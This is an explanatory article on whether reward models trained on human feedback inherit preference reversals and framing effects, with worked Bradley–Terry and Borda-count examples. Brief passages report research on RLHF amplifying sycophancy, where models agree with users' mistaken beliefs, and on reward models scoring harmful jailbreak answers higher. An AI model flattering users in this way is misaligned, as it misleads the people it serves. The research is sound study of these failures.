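# Whether AI Systems Trained on Human Feedback Inherit Preference Reversals and Framing Effects

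## What are preference reversals and framing effects, and how does training on human feedback work?

A preference reversal occurs when people switch which of two options they prefer because only the method of asking has changed. A framing effect occurs when people judge the same facts differently because of the wording. Psychologists have documented both for more than fifty years, mostly with gambles, household goods and imaginary policy choices. The effects may also matter for artificial intelligence, because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on human judgements of the models' answers. A person might pick the better of two answers or score a single answer from 1 to 5. If the method of asking can reverse people's judgements, the trained model could inherit the reversal.

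Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine that they were music majors shopping for a music dictionary in a used book store, with between $10 and $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who read about both said they would pay an average of $27 for the bigger dictionary and $19 for the neater one. The preference reversed among students who read about only one dictionary and believed the store had no other. They offered $24 for the neater one and $20 for the bigger one. All the students answered the same question in dollars, so the only difference was whether they saw one dictionary or both. Judging options side by side is called joint evaluation, and judging each option without seeing the others is called separate evaluation.

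The gap in joint evaluation was far too large to be chance, but the gap in separate evaluation, taken alone, missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.1). Hsee mainly tested whether the gap between the dictionaries changed from one mode to the other, and it clearly did (p < 0.001). The contradiction is between groups of similar people who answered under different conditions, not within any individual student's answers.

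### Choosing, pricing and rewording

The best-known reversal is older and occurs between choosing and pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, ran three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. The students saw pairs of bets in which one bet had the better chance of winning and the other had the bigger prize. They chose one bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately. Students who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

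An interview transcript records one student's answers about two bets. Bet A gave 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B gave 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. The average returns were about 385 points for A and 386 for B. The student chose B all three times, yet he bid 500, 650 and 550 points for A and 400 each time for B. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

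Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the pattern to a starting point that people use when pricing a bet but not when choosing between two. People naming a price begin with the amount to win and adjust it downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually not far enough, so the size of the prize dominates prices but not choices. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same kind of reversal among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, so the effect is not confined to students in a laboratory.

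Changing the wording of a question can also change people's preferences, even when the type of response stays the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered two programmes against it. The first would save 200 people. The second gave a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72 percent chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 percent chose the second programme. Saving 200 of 600 people and losing 400 of 600 are the same outcome, so the wording alone shifted the majority from the certain option to the gamble.

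Lichtenstein and Slovic varied the kind of answer people had to give, and Tversky and Kahneman varied how the options were described. Hsee's dictionary study varied only what else the buyer could see. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes the evaluation scale, which is the kind of response requested, such as a choice, a price or a rating, from the evaluation mode, which is whether people evaluate the options jointly or separately.

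People have to consider both options to choose between them, but they tend to price or rate an option on its own. An early experiment, which Hsee and colleagues describe, changed both the type of judgement and whether participants saw the options together. Participants imagined splitting money with a neighbour to settle a dispute. When they saw two settlements together and were asked which was more acceptable, 75 percent preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour over $500 each. When they rated one settlement at a time, 71 percent gave the even split the better score. This is perhaps the most instructive of the classic designs for AI feedback, because choosing between two answers and scoring a single answer are the two standard ways of collecting judgements of a model's output.

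### Why a comparison changes the weights

Hsee explains this with the evaluability hypothesis. Evaluability is how easily a person can tell whether an attribute's value is good or bad without something to compare it to. Most students know that a torn cover is a defect, but very few know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary.

People can judge an attribute easily when they know its usual value, or its best and worst values. Hsee and colleagues tested this by asking 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential on a scale from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score from an invented exam: 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400. Some students were told only that higher scores were better, and their average ratings varied little across the four scores, from 5.1 to 5.8. Others were told that the average score was 1,250. Their average ratings were 4.6 and 4.7 for the two scores below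 that average, and 6.4 and 6.8 for the two above it. Students who were told that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 gave average ratings of 3.0, 4.0, 6.5 and 8.3, in order from the lowest score to the highest.

A reversal needs two attributes that favor different options. The big dictionary has 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the neat one has 10,000 entries and an intact cover. Buyers who see only one of them cannot tell whether its number of entries is good, so the cover has more influence on the price they offer, and the neat dictionary gets the higher price. Buyers who see both can tell that one has twice as many entries, so the number affects their offers more. Comparison adds much less to the effect of the cover, because buyers could already judge it. If the number of entries matters enough to them, they offer more for the big dictionary.

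So the hypothesis predicts that the option whose advantage is hard to judge alone should win side by side, and the option with the obvious advantage should win in isolation. Hsee tested this by asking students to set a salary for a programmer who would work in an unfamiliar language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. The students confirmed that they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than of what the number of programs meant (3.7 against 2.1 on a four-point scale). Preferences reversed in the predicted direction, although in this study the side-by-side result was the one that was weak on its own (p = 0.1).

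The most convincing test eliminates a reversal. Hsee asked students to evaluate two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had a "total harmonic distortion" of 0.003 percent, while the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01 percent. He told students that lower distortion meant better sound. Their preference reversed depending on whether they judged the machines together or separately. Other students also read that most machines on the market fall between 0.002 and 0.012 percent. This made the distortion figure somewhat easier to judge, and the reversal disappeared.

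| Option | Separate evaluation | Joint evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer, 70 KY programs, grade average 3.0 | $26,800 | $33,200 |
| Programmer, 10 KY programs, grade average 4.9 | $32,700 | $31,200 |
| CD changer with better sound, 5 discs | $212 | $228 |
| CD changer with worse sound, 20 discs | $256 | $204 |
| Better sound, 5 discs, range of distortion given | $222 | $222 |
| Worse sound, 20 discs, range of distortion given | $177 | $186 |

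*Average salary or price that students were willing to pay, from Hsee and colleagues.*

In a companion experiment, Hsee described two televisions to students by scores for picture clarity and warranty, explaining only that higher scores were better. This made both attributes equally obscure, and no preference reversal appeared. When the same students learned that the warranty score was a number of months, a reversal appeared (p < 0.01).

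These manipulations count against a rival account, on which people give more weight to the more important attribute in joint evaluation. That account fits the dictionary result. But telling buyers the normal range of distortion figures does not change how much they care about sound relative to capacity, so the rival account predicts that the reversal would persist, and it did not. Hsee and colleagues accept that a mechanism other than evaluability may explain the neighbours' dispute. People may follow what they want when they see one settlement, and what they think they should do when they see two. Hsee and colleagues also treat the choice-and-pricing reversal as a separate phenomenon with its own explanation.

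Evaluability depends on both the judge and the thing being judged. An admissions officer can interpret a test score that means nothing to a layman. A traveller may know what fifty dollars is worth but not whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country. Similarly, a professional programmer could probably tell from one piece of code whether it handles errors well, while someone else would need a second piece for comparison.

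### When less is better

In the examples so far, each option had some advantage, so one could defend the students by saying that covers and entries both matter. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, ruled out that defence by using two sets of dinnerware in a clearance sale, one of which included everything in the other. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. It therefore had seven more usable pieces than the smaller set, 31 in all.

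In a study of 104 students, those who saw only the larger set would pay $23.25 on average, while those who saw only the smaller set would pay $32.69. Students who saw both sets would pay more for the larger one, $32.03 compared with $29.70 for the smaller. People who see only the larger set can easily tell that it is damaged, because nine pieces are broken, but they have trouble judging how much 31 good pieces are worth.

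Hsee found the same with ice cream. In separate evaluation, students would pay $2.26 for seven ounces in an overfilled five-ounce cup and $1.66 for eight ounces in an underfilled ten-ounce cup. In joint evaluation, they would pay more for the eight ounces ($1.85 against $1.56). Gifts showed a related pattern in separate evaluation. Students thought a friend who gave a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50 was more generous than a friend who gave a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500.

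Hsee points out that only the experimenter could see that one option was better, so these students did not knowingly prefer less. People mostly use what they buy without the alternative beside them, so Hsee does not conclude that joint evaluation is always the better guide.

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, closely repeated the gift, ice cream and dinnerware studies and called the outcome "mostly successful". The abstract of a later talk on the replication, SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), gives the effect sizes for 403 participants. People who judged the options separately again valued the lesser one more in all three studies, by 0.99 standard deviations for the gifts (0.70 in the original), 0.32 for the ice cream (originally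 0.74) and 0.76 for the dinnerware (originally 0.97). The ice cream effect was less than half its original size.

The unsurprising joint-evaluation result replicated less well. New participants who saw both dinnerware sets showed no statistically significant preference for the larger one, even though it contained the whole of the smaller one. A full reversal requires one option to win in separate evaluation and the other to win in joint evaluation, so for the dinnerware the replication supports a large shift between the modes better than it supports a complete reversal. Tests for such effects in AI systems would therefore be more informative if they measured the size of the shift as well as the number of full reversals.

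### From judgements to a trained model

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no training on instructions or feedback, so it makes a poor assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts a base model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law and an international convention on plant varieties.

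Developers first train the base model on example conversations, so that it answers questions and then stops. Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes next, and it proceeds in this order:

1. The current model produces two or more answers to the same prompt. Because the model samples its words with some randomness, the answers differ.
2. Raters, the people whose judgements train or test the system, say which answer is better (a pairwise comparison) or give an answer a score on a fixed scale (a rating).
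3. Developers fit a reward model to these judgements. This is usually a second language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number.
4. The language model produces fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from where it started.

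Teams may repeat this process several times, using new answers from the improved model each time. Meta collected the comparisons for its language model Llama 2 in 14 stages. Some newer algorithms skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

Step 3 exists because raters are slow and expensive, while a reward model can score as many answers as the training run requires. The drawback is that in step 4 the language model learns from a numerical imitation of people's judgements rather than from people directly, so any regular quirk in that imitation becomes part of what the training rewards.

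Human feedback is now only one part of how models are trained. Lambert describes it as mostly a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. For mathematics and programming, developers also reward answers that a computer can check. They also use language models in place of human raters, and the balance between human and AI feedback in the newest models is not public. Preference reversals are most relevant where no automatic check exists and somebody has to judge which answer is better.

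### The formula in the middle

The step from comparisons to scores rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choices between pairs. It assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. In the form that reward models use, it reads:

P(A beats B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

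Here x is the prompt, and A and B are two answers to it. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater who sees x prefers A to B. The reward model's scores for the two answers are r(x, A) and r(x, B), which can be positive or negative. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where exp is the exponential function, turns any number into a probability.

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by three points has about a 95 percent chance. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another answer's score.

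To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss for each comparison in the data:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer much higher than the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected answer higher. If the model puts A one point ahead of B and the rater also chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together until B's eventually passes A's. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where they best predict the raters' choices.

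In the terms of the classic experiments, a rater who compares two answers is in joint evaluation, but the reward model scores each answer separately, given only the prompt and that answer, before the formula subtracts one score from the other. The score r(x, A) therefore cannot vary with the answer the rater saw beside A. Lambert notes that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong.

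### Where context can enter

Each classic effect could plausibly enter this process at some point. The user's prompt, which raters read first, may already frame the question. For example, a user could describe the same operation as one that 90 percent of patients survive or as one that kills 10 percent. Raters may favour different advice depending on the description, but experiments are needed to establish whether they do.

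Raters also work from written instructions. Companies that buy feedback agree on these with the supplier beforehand, and Lambert describes them as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Instructions can tell raters which qualities to value, and they can also change how easy a quality is to judge. Suppose a guideline said that good answers to medical questions usually cite two to four sources. A rater who saw one answer alone could then tell whether its number of citations was high or low, just as people could judge a CD changer's distortion figure once they knew the range of such figures. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

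The layout of the interface determines whether people judge answers together or one at a time. An early interface from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had the rater talk with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers and asked which they liked better. Other services put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under a single answer. Image generators such as Midjourney display several pictures at once and record which one the user selects. Lambert calls the design of such interfaces more of an art than a science, because few people have studied how small changes in them affect people's judgement. Response speed may also matter, since users can think a model is less intelligent when it replies too fast.

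However, the layout of a rating task does not guarantee purely joint or purely separate evaluation. Hsee and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum, because a person who judges options one after another remembers the earlier ones. A rater who has already scored fifty answers can compare the next one with them, even if it is shown alone.

Raters may score answers individually or compare them, a difference that resembles the one between pricing and choosing in preference reversals. A rater may score one answer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), or place a pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties, and then kept only which answer the rater preferred. Ratings can also be converted into comparisons. One common method pairs the highest-rated answer to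 a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, and the result looks exactly like a pair that a rater compared side by side.

The standard reward model receives only one of these four sources of context, the prompt, which is x in the formula. It can therefore learn, in principle, that the same advice earns different scores when the prompt is worded differently. It doesn't receive the instructions, the layout or the scale. If any of these biased the raters towards, say, answers with an obvious virtue over answers with a subtle one, that bias remains in the data as if it were a fact about the answers.

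Google DeepMind safety researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that training on human feedback optimises a system to produce whatever raters endorse, and that bias sometimes leads people to endorse things they would reject on reflection. They write that such biases "likely also affect human rater preference judgments", which makes it harder for a reward model to learn what people really prefer and value.

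Their main example is length. Reward models tend to score longer answers higher, even when the extra words add nothing. Shah and colleagues offer several explanations, which could all be true. Raters may reward informative answers, which happen to be longer, so the reward model mistakes length for informativeness. Raters may simply like long answers. Or, when they are tired or cannot follow the content, they may fall back on the rule that longer is better. This last explanation is close to the evaluability hypothesis, because length, like the torn cover, is easy to judge at a glance, while accuracy takes work to judge.

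The paper also names other biases that could affect raters, including favouring whatever comes first or last, tending to agree, and preferring answers that match their own views. The list does not include reversals between joint and separate evaluation or name framing effects, though Shah and colleagues say it is not exhaustive. When they write "likely", they are drawing an inference about raters from general psychology. They cite no experiment in which raters were asked to judge the same answers in two different ways.

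## What does a reward model learn from raters who contradict themselves?

Suppose raters prefer answer A when they see A and B together, but give B the higher score when they see one answer at a time. A reward model trained on their judgements could "inherit" this contradiction in three senses. It could reverse as the raters do, ranking A above B in one setting and below it in the other. It could always rank the answers as raters do in just one of the settings. Or it could blend the two sets of judgements, producing scores that match neither.

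A tester who asked the same question both ways would detect the contradiction if the model's preference reversed. If the model instead takes one side or blends the two, its scores are consistent, so the tester would find nothing wrong even though many of the raters' judgements disagree with those scores.

### What a single score can represent

The standard reward model scores one answer at a time. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls this type pointwise, while pairwise models receive two answers and pick one. A pointwise model gives A the same score whether or not anyone also scores B, so its ranking cannot reverse between joint and separate evaluation, however strongly its raters' preferences do. It can only learn one of the raters' conflicting preferences or a blend of them. The same is true of effects that come from the raters' instructions or the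 rating scale.

Framing effects are different because the prompt is an input to the reward model. If raters favour different advice when a user describes an operation by its death rate instead of its survival rate, the model can learn both preferences. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses the term "preference instability" when a reward model's preference flips after a change that preserves the meaning of the prompt or the answers. Such a flip could come from the raters or from the model's own errors, so it does not by itself show that the model inherited a framing effect.

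A reward model can also learn a reversal between joint and separate evaluation when the user's prompt describes the options. For example, one user might describe two music dictionaries, one of them torn, and ask what each is worth, while another user describes only the torn one. Because the prompts differ, the reward model can score a high valuation of the torn dictionary higher in one conversation and a low valuation higher in the other. But it cannot change its ranking of two chatbot answers based on whether the rater saw them together or separately.

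Training a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimisation (DPO). As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, DPO replaces the explicit reward with an implicit one and has the same difficulty combining conflicting preferences.

### Judges that receive both answers

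An AI judge can compare two answers in one prompt or score them one at a time, so its design allows its preferences to reverse. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four Llama and Qwen models judge answers both ways. In one test, the paired answers followed a set of formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, they gave identical scores to 85 to 93 percent of the pairs. When they compared the answers side by side, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of cases.

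In another test, Tripathi and colleagues took the answer that a judge had liked less and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This flipped the judge's preference in about 35 percent of side-by-side comparisons, but in only 9 percent when the judge scored the answers separately. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for two small OpenAI models. The models gave two sets of answers average scores that did not differ significantly, yet they picked winners when comparing the answers in pairs, and often picked a different winner when asked again.

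These results show that an AI judge's verdict depends on how someone asks for it, although a tie under one method and a winner under the other is not a full reversal. *J1* (2025) notes that swapping the order of two answers can also flip a pairwise judge's verdict, and that scoring each answer separately avoids this by design.

### A worked example

The arithmetic of blending is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose raters care about two qualities, accuracy and polish, each on a ten-point scale. Answer A has accuracy 8 and polish 4. Answer B has accuracy 6 and polish 7. Accuracy is hard to judge without a comparison, so it counts for more when raters see both answers. Side by side, raters give accuracy a weight of 1.0 and polish a weight of 0.4:

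A: (1.0 × 8) + (0.4 × 4) = 9.6

B: (1.0 × 6) + (0.4 × 7) = 8.8

A leads by 0.8. When raters see one answer at a time, the weights become 0.4 for accuracy and 0.7 for polish:

A: (0.4 × 8) + (0.7 × 4) = 6.0

B: (0.4 × 6) + (0.7 × 7) = 7.3

B now leads by 1.3. The direction of the change in weights is an assumption based on the torn dictionary example. Tripathi and colleagues found the opposite in the AI judges they tested, which gave more weight to style when comparing answers.

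Suppose also that the raters' noise follows the Bradley–Terry model, and that developers turn the separate ratings into comparisons by recording which answer scored higher. Raters who see both answers then choose A with probability σ(0.8) = 0.690, while A wins a comparison made from separate ratings with probability σ(−1.3) = 0.214. If developers pool equal numbers of both kinds of comparison, A wins (0.690 + 0.214) / 2 = 0.452 of the time.

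The reward model does not distinguish between the two sources of data, so it fits a single gap in scores that makes A win 45.2 percent of the time. Solving σ(gap) = 0.452 gives a gap of log(0.452 / 0.548) = −0.19, so B scores 0.19 higher than A.

| Judgements in the training data | How often A wins | Gap in the learned scores |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side only | 69% | A ahead by 0.80 |
| One at a time only | 21% | B ahead by 1.30 |
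| Equal numbers of both | 45% | B ahead by 0.19 |

In the first two rows, the model learns one of the two conflicting preferences, and in the third it learns a blend of them. No rater in the example holds the blended view. Raters who see both answers together prefer A, and raters who see one at a time clearly prefer B, but the model scores the two answers nearly equally.

The result also depends on what share of the judgements came from side-by-side comparisons. At about 60 percent, the two answers would tie, and any larger share would put A ahead. A team that changed the proportions to save money could therefore change which answer its model ranks higher, even if no rater changed their mind.

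The blended gap is also smaller than the plain average of the two gaps, which would be 0.25 in B's favour. Comparisons record which answer won, not by how much, so the blended gap doesn't fully reflect a strong preference. If the raters' judgments had no noise, everyone who saw both answers together would choose A, everyone who saw one at a time would favour B, and an equal mix of the two groups would produce a tie.

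The reward model also cannot distinguish these raters from a group that never reversed but had a weak preference for B of 0.19 however the question was asked, because both groups would produce the same 45 to 55 split. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences.

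### How further training enlarges the error

A lead of 0.19 looks harmless, but developers go on to train a language model against these scores. In the idealised version of that step, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(β × score)

where β is larger when developers set a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Suppose the language model initially gives A and B equally often. With the blended scores, B's share rises to 55 percent at β = 1, 72 percent at β = 5, 87 percent at β = 10 and 98 percent at β = 20, even though raters were almost evenly divided. If the side-by-side weights are the right ones, which is open to dispute, the model at β = 20 has learned to give the worse answer nearly every time.

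A wrong weight also affects answers that no rater has judged. Suppose the reward model learned only from separate ratings, and the language model can also write answer C, with accuracy 4 and polish 10. The separate weights give C a score of 8.6, higher than B's 7.3 and A's 6.0. With the side-by-side weights, C scores 8.0 and is the worst of the three. If the language model starts out giving each answer equally often, even β = 1 raises C's share to 74 percent. Replacing A with B lowers the side-by-side score by 0.8, while replacing A with C lowers it by 1.6. The reward model overvalues polish relative to accuracy beyond the one pair the raters misjudged, and training pushes the language model toward polish as far as the available answers allow.

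*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a version of this for any property of an answer. When training pressure is weak, the change in how often the property appears is approximately β times the property's covariance with the reward across the starting model's answers. So polish becomes more common if the more polished of those answers tend to score higher. Under strong pressure, a few rare answers with extreme scores can reverse the direction of the change.

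The starting model limits the size of the change. If that model gave B only 1 percent of the time rather than half the time, the blended scores at β = 10 would raise B's share to about 6 percent instead of 87 percent.

Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This supports the worked example's step from a bias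 in the scores to a larger bias in behaviour, although the experiment tested agreement rather than joint and separate evaluation.

### The method of asking as hidden context

The worked example has only two answers. With more than two, the blend follows a rule that voting theorists have studied for centuries. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' feedback but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or the rater's objective. The way raters are asked for feedback also fits this definition.

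They prove that a reward model trained in the standard way on comparisons with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer from the set. Each of these probabilities is itself an average over the methods of asking, like the 45.2 percent above.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the reward model's scores rank answers in the same order as their Borda counts. Training stops improving the fit when each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its average actual chance, which is its Borda count. The predicted average rises with the answer's score, so answers with higher Borda counts must have higher scores.

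The ranking of A and B can therefore depend on the other answers in the data. If we add an answer D with accuracy 9 and polish 0, its value is 9.0 to raters who compare answers side by side and 3.6 to raters who see one at a time. In the equal mix, A beats D 78 percent of the time and B beats D 71 percent of the time. With D in the set, B still has the higher Borda count. But if the set contains two almost identical versions of D, A's average chance of winning is 67.2 percent and B's is 65.8 percent, so A overtakes B even though no rater has changed their view of either. Near-copies are common because a language model often writes the same answer in slightly different words.

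This happens because the mixture doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry model, although each method of asking fits it perfectly on its own. The direct comparisons put B ahead of A by 0.19, but the comparisons with D imply that A is ahead of B by 0.36, and no single set of scores can satisfy both. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training produces the scores whose predictions come closest to the pooled win rates, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data.

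The Borda count averages over z, but it does not measure how much people value each answer on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority badly need the information. The average benefit of mentioning the grant is high, but a model trained on comparisons learns to leave it out. They prove that no method can always recover the average value of an answer from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

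Hidden context is less of a problem when it acts like random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if the noise disturbs every answer's value independently and in the same way. Switching between joint and separate evaluation does not meet this requirement, because it lowers the value of answers whose strengths are hard to see alone and favours answers whose strengths are obvious. Collecting more judgements would not cancel out this bias.

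The proof assumes unlimited data, random pairing of answers and a model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models use the same parameters to score every answer, which can cause other failures. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a simple linear reward model can rank one answer below another even when every rater preferred the first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed the effect of hidden context, in this case the raters' instructions, on real data. Anthropic had asked some raters to choose the more helpful answer and others to choose the more harmless one, then released the comparisons together. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on the whole, and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4 percent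 of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 3.7 percent for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1 percent for the model trained on both.

### Assuming the wrong kind of rater

The Bradley–Terry model treats raters as noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose what they value more but make more errors when the options are close. A rater who weighs the options' qualities differently depending on how the question is asked doesn't fit that assumption. Most research on how much harm this mismatch does comes from robotics, where a machine infers what a person wants by watching what they do.

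Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one alarming result and one reassuring one. The alarming one is that a tiny error in the assumed model of the person can lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every situation, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

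The reassuring result assumes a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, which rules out such cases. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla attractive again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person, so halving the modelling error halves that limit. In simulations, and with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, more accurate models of the person also led to more accurate inferred rewards. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed. As Hong and colleagues changed their assumed player from a near-perfect pilot to one closer to how people really played, their estimate of the goal steadily improved.

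In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with different biases, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an illusion of control, and tried to infer each person's reward from their behaviour. Assuming that a biased person was rational apart from random errors could give a worse estimate than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. But when the inference correctly modelled the person's bias, most kinds of irrational behaviour, at some strength, revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did.

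A driving simulation by Chan and colleagues shows how short-sighted behavior can reveal more about a driver's goals than far-sighted behavior. A driver who plans well ahead merges behind the car in front whether or not they care about speed, so watching them reveals very little. A short-sighted driver swerves off the road to overtake if they care a lot about speed, but not if they care less. The simulated driver had one of four possible sets of goals. Watching the most short-sighted driver supplied about half the information needed to identify the right set, while watching the most far-sighted one supplied almost none.

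The two papers' findings are more compatible than they seem. Hong and colleagues show that the harm is at most proportional to the modelling error, while Chan and colleagues show how bad the results can be when that error is large. A preference reversal is a large error, so the limit offers little reassurance. In the worked example, a model that assumes side-by-side weights predicts that A will win 69 percent of the time, but A wins only 21 percent of the comparisons made from separate ratings. Both papers suggest that a better model of the rater would help, and Chan and colleagues found that getting the type of bias right was often enough, even when its strength was wrong. Neither paper studied people comparing text, though *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) has since extended this work to human feedback on language models.

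A reversal could be useful evidence. If raters prefer A to B side by side but rate B higher when they see one answer at a time, developers can infer that people struggle to judge A's advantage without a comparison, which consistent ratings would not reveal. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) uses a related idea to teach robots. It assumes that context changes how much a feature matters but not what the person wants. For example, distance from a stove matters more when the stove is hot, even though the person's wish for safety is constant. In tests with simulated users, modelling the two separately reached the same accuracy as other methods with a tenth of the comparisons. The robot is given the context, however, and a reward model could use the same approach only if its data recorded how raters made each judgement. That information is lost once developers convert ratings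 into comparisons and pool them, because the standard format records only the prompt, winner and loser.

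## Do raters judge answers differently side by side and one at a time?

The worked example assumed that raters weigh an answer's qualities differently when another answer is beside it. Students did this when they judged dictionaries and dinnerware. Raters of AI answers might not, because they work from written criteria and have usually read many similar answers.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) made the first direct test in *Peering Through Preferences*. They had Alpaca-7B, a small early language model, write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions, then collected both ratings and comparisons of the same answers. People from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged 500 pairs of these answers. Thirteen of them saw one answer at a time and scored it from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw both answers and either picked the better one or marked them as equal, an option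 they were told to use sparingly. Both groups had the same guidelines, which were to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and to use their own judgement. Four people judged each item, and the main results combine three of those four judgements. As in Hsee's studies, any contradiction is between groups rather than within one person.

GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, also judged both ways, giving 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons.

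Bansal and colleagues compared the two methods by turning the ratings into comparisons, in which the answer with the higher score won and equal scores made a tie. The methods gave different results for 59.4 percent of the pairs that people judged and 58 percent of those that GPT-3.5 judged. The paper's introduction swaps these two figures, but its results table is clear.

| Result of the two methods | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
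|---|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie under both | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie under one method, winner under the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

*Calculated from the results of Bansal and colleagues. Rounding keeps the first column from adding up to 100.*

In about three quarters of the human disagreements, and 85 percent of GPT-3.5's, one method gave a tie and the other a preference, so the disagreement rate of nearly 60 percent mostly reflects ties rather than reversed preferences. Such a tie may just mean that the scale was too coarse. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score two answers from 1 to 5 and then choose between them, with both answers in view throughout. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases.

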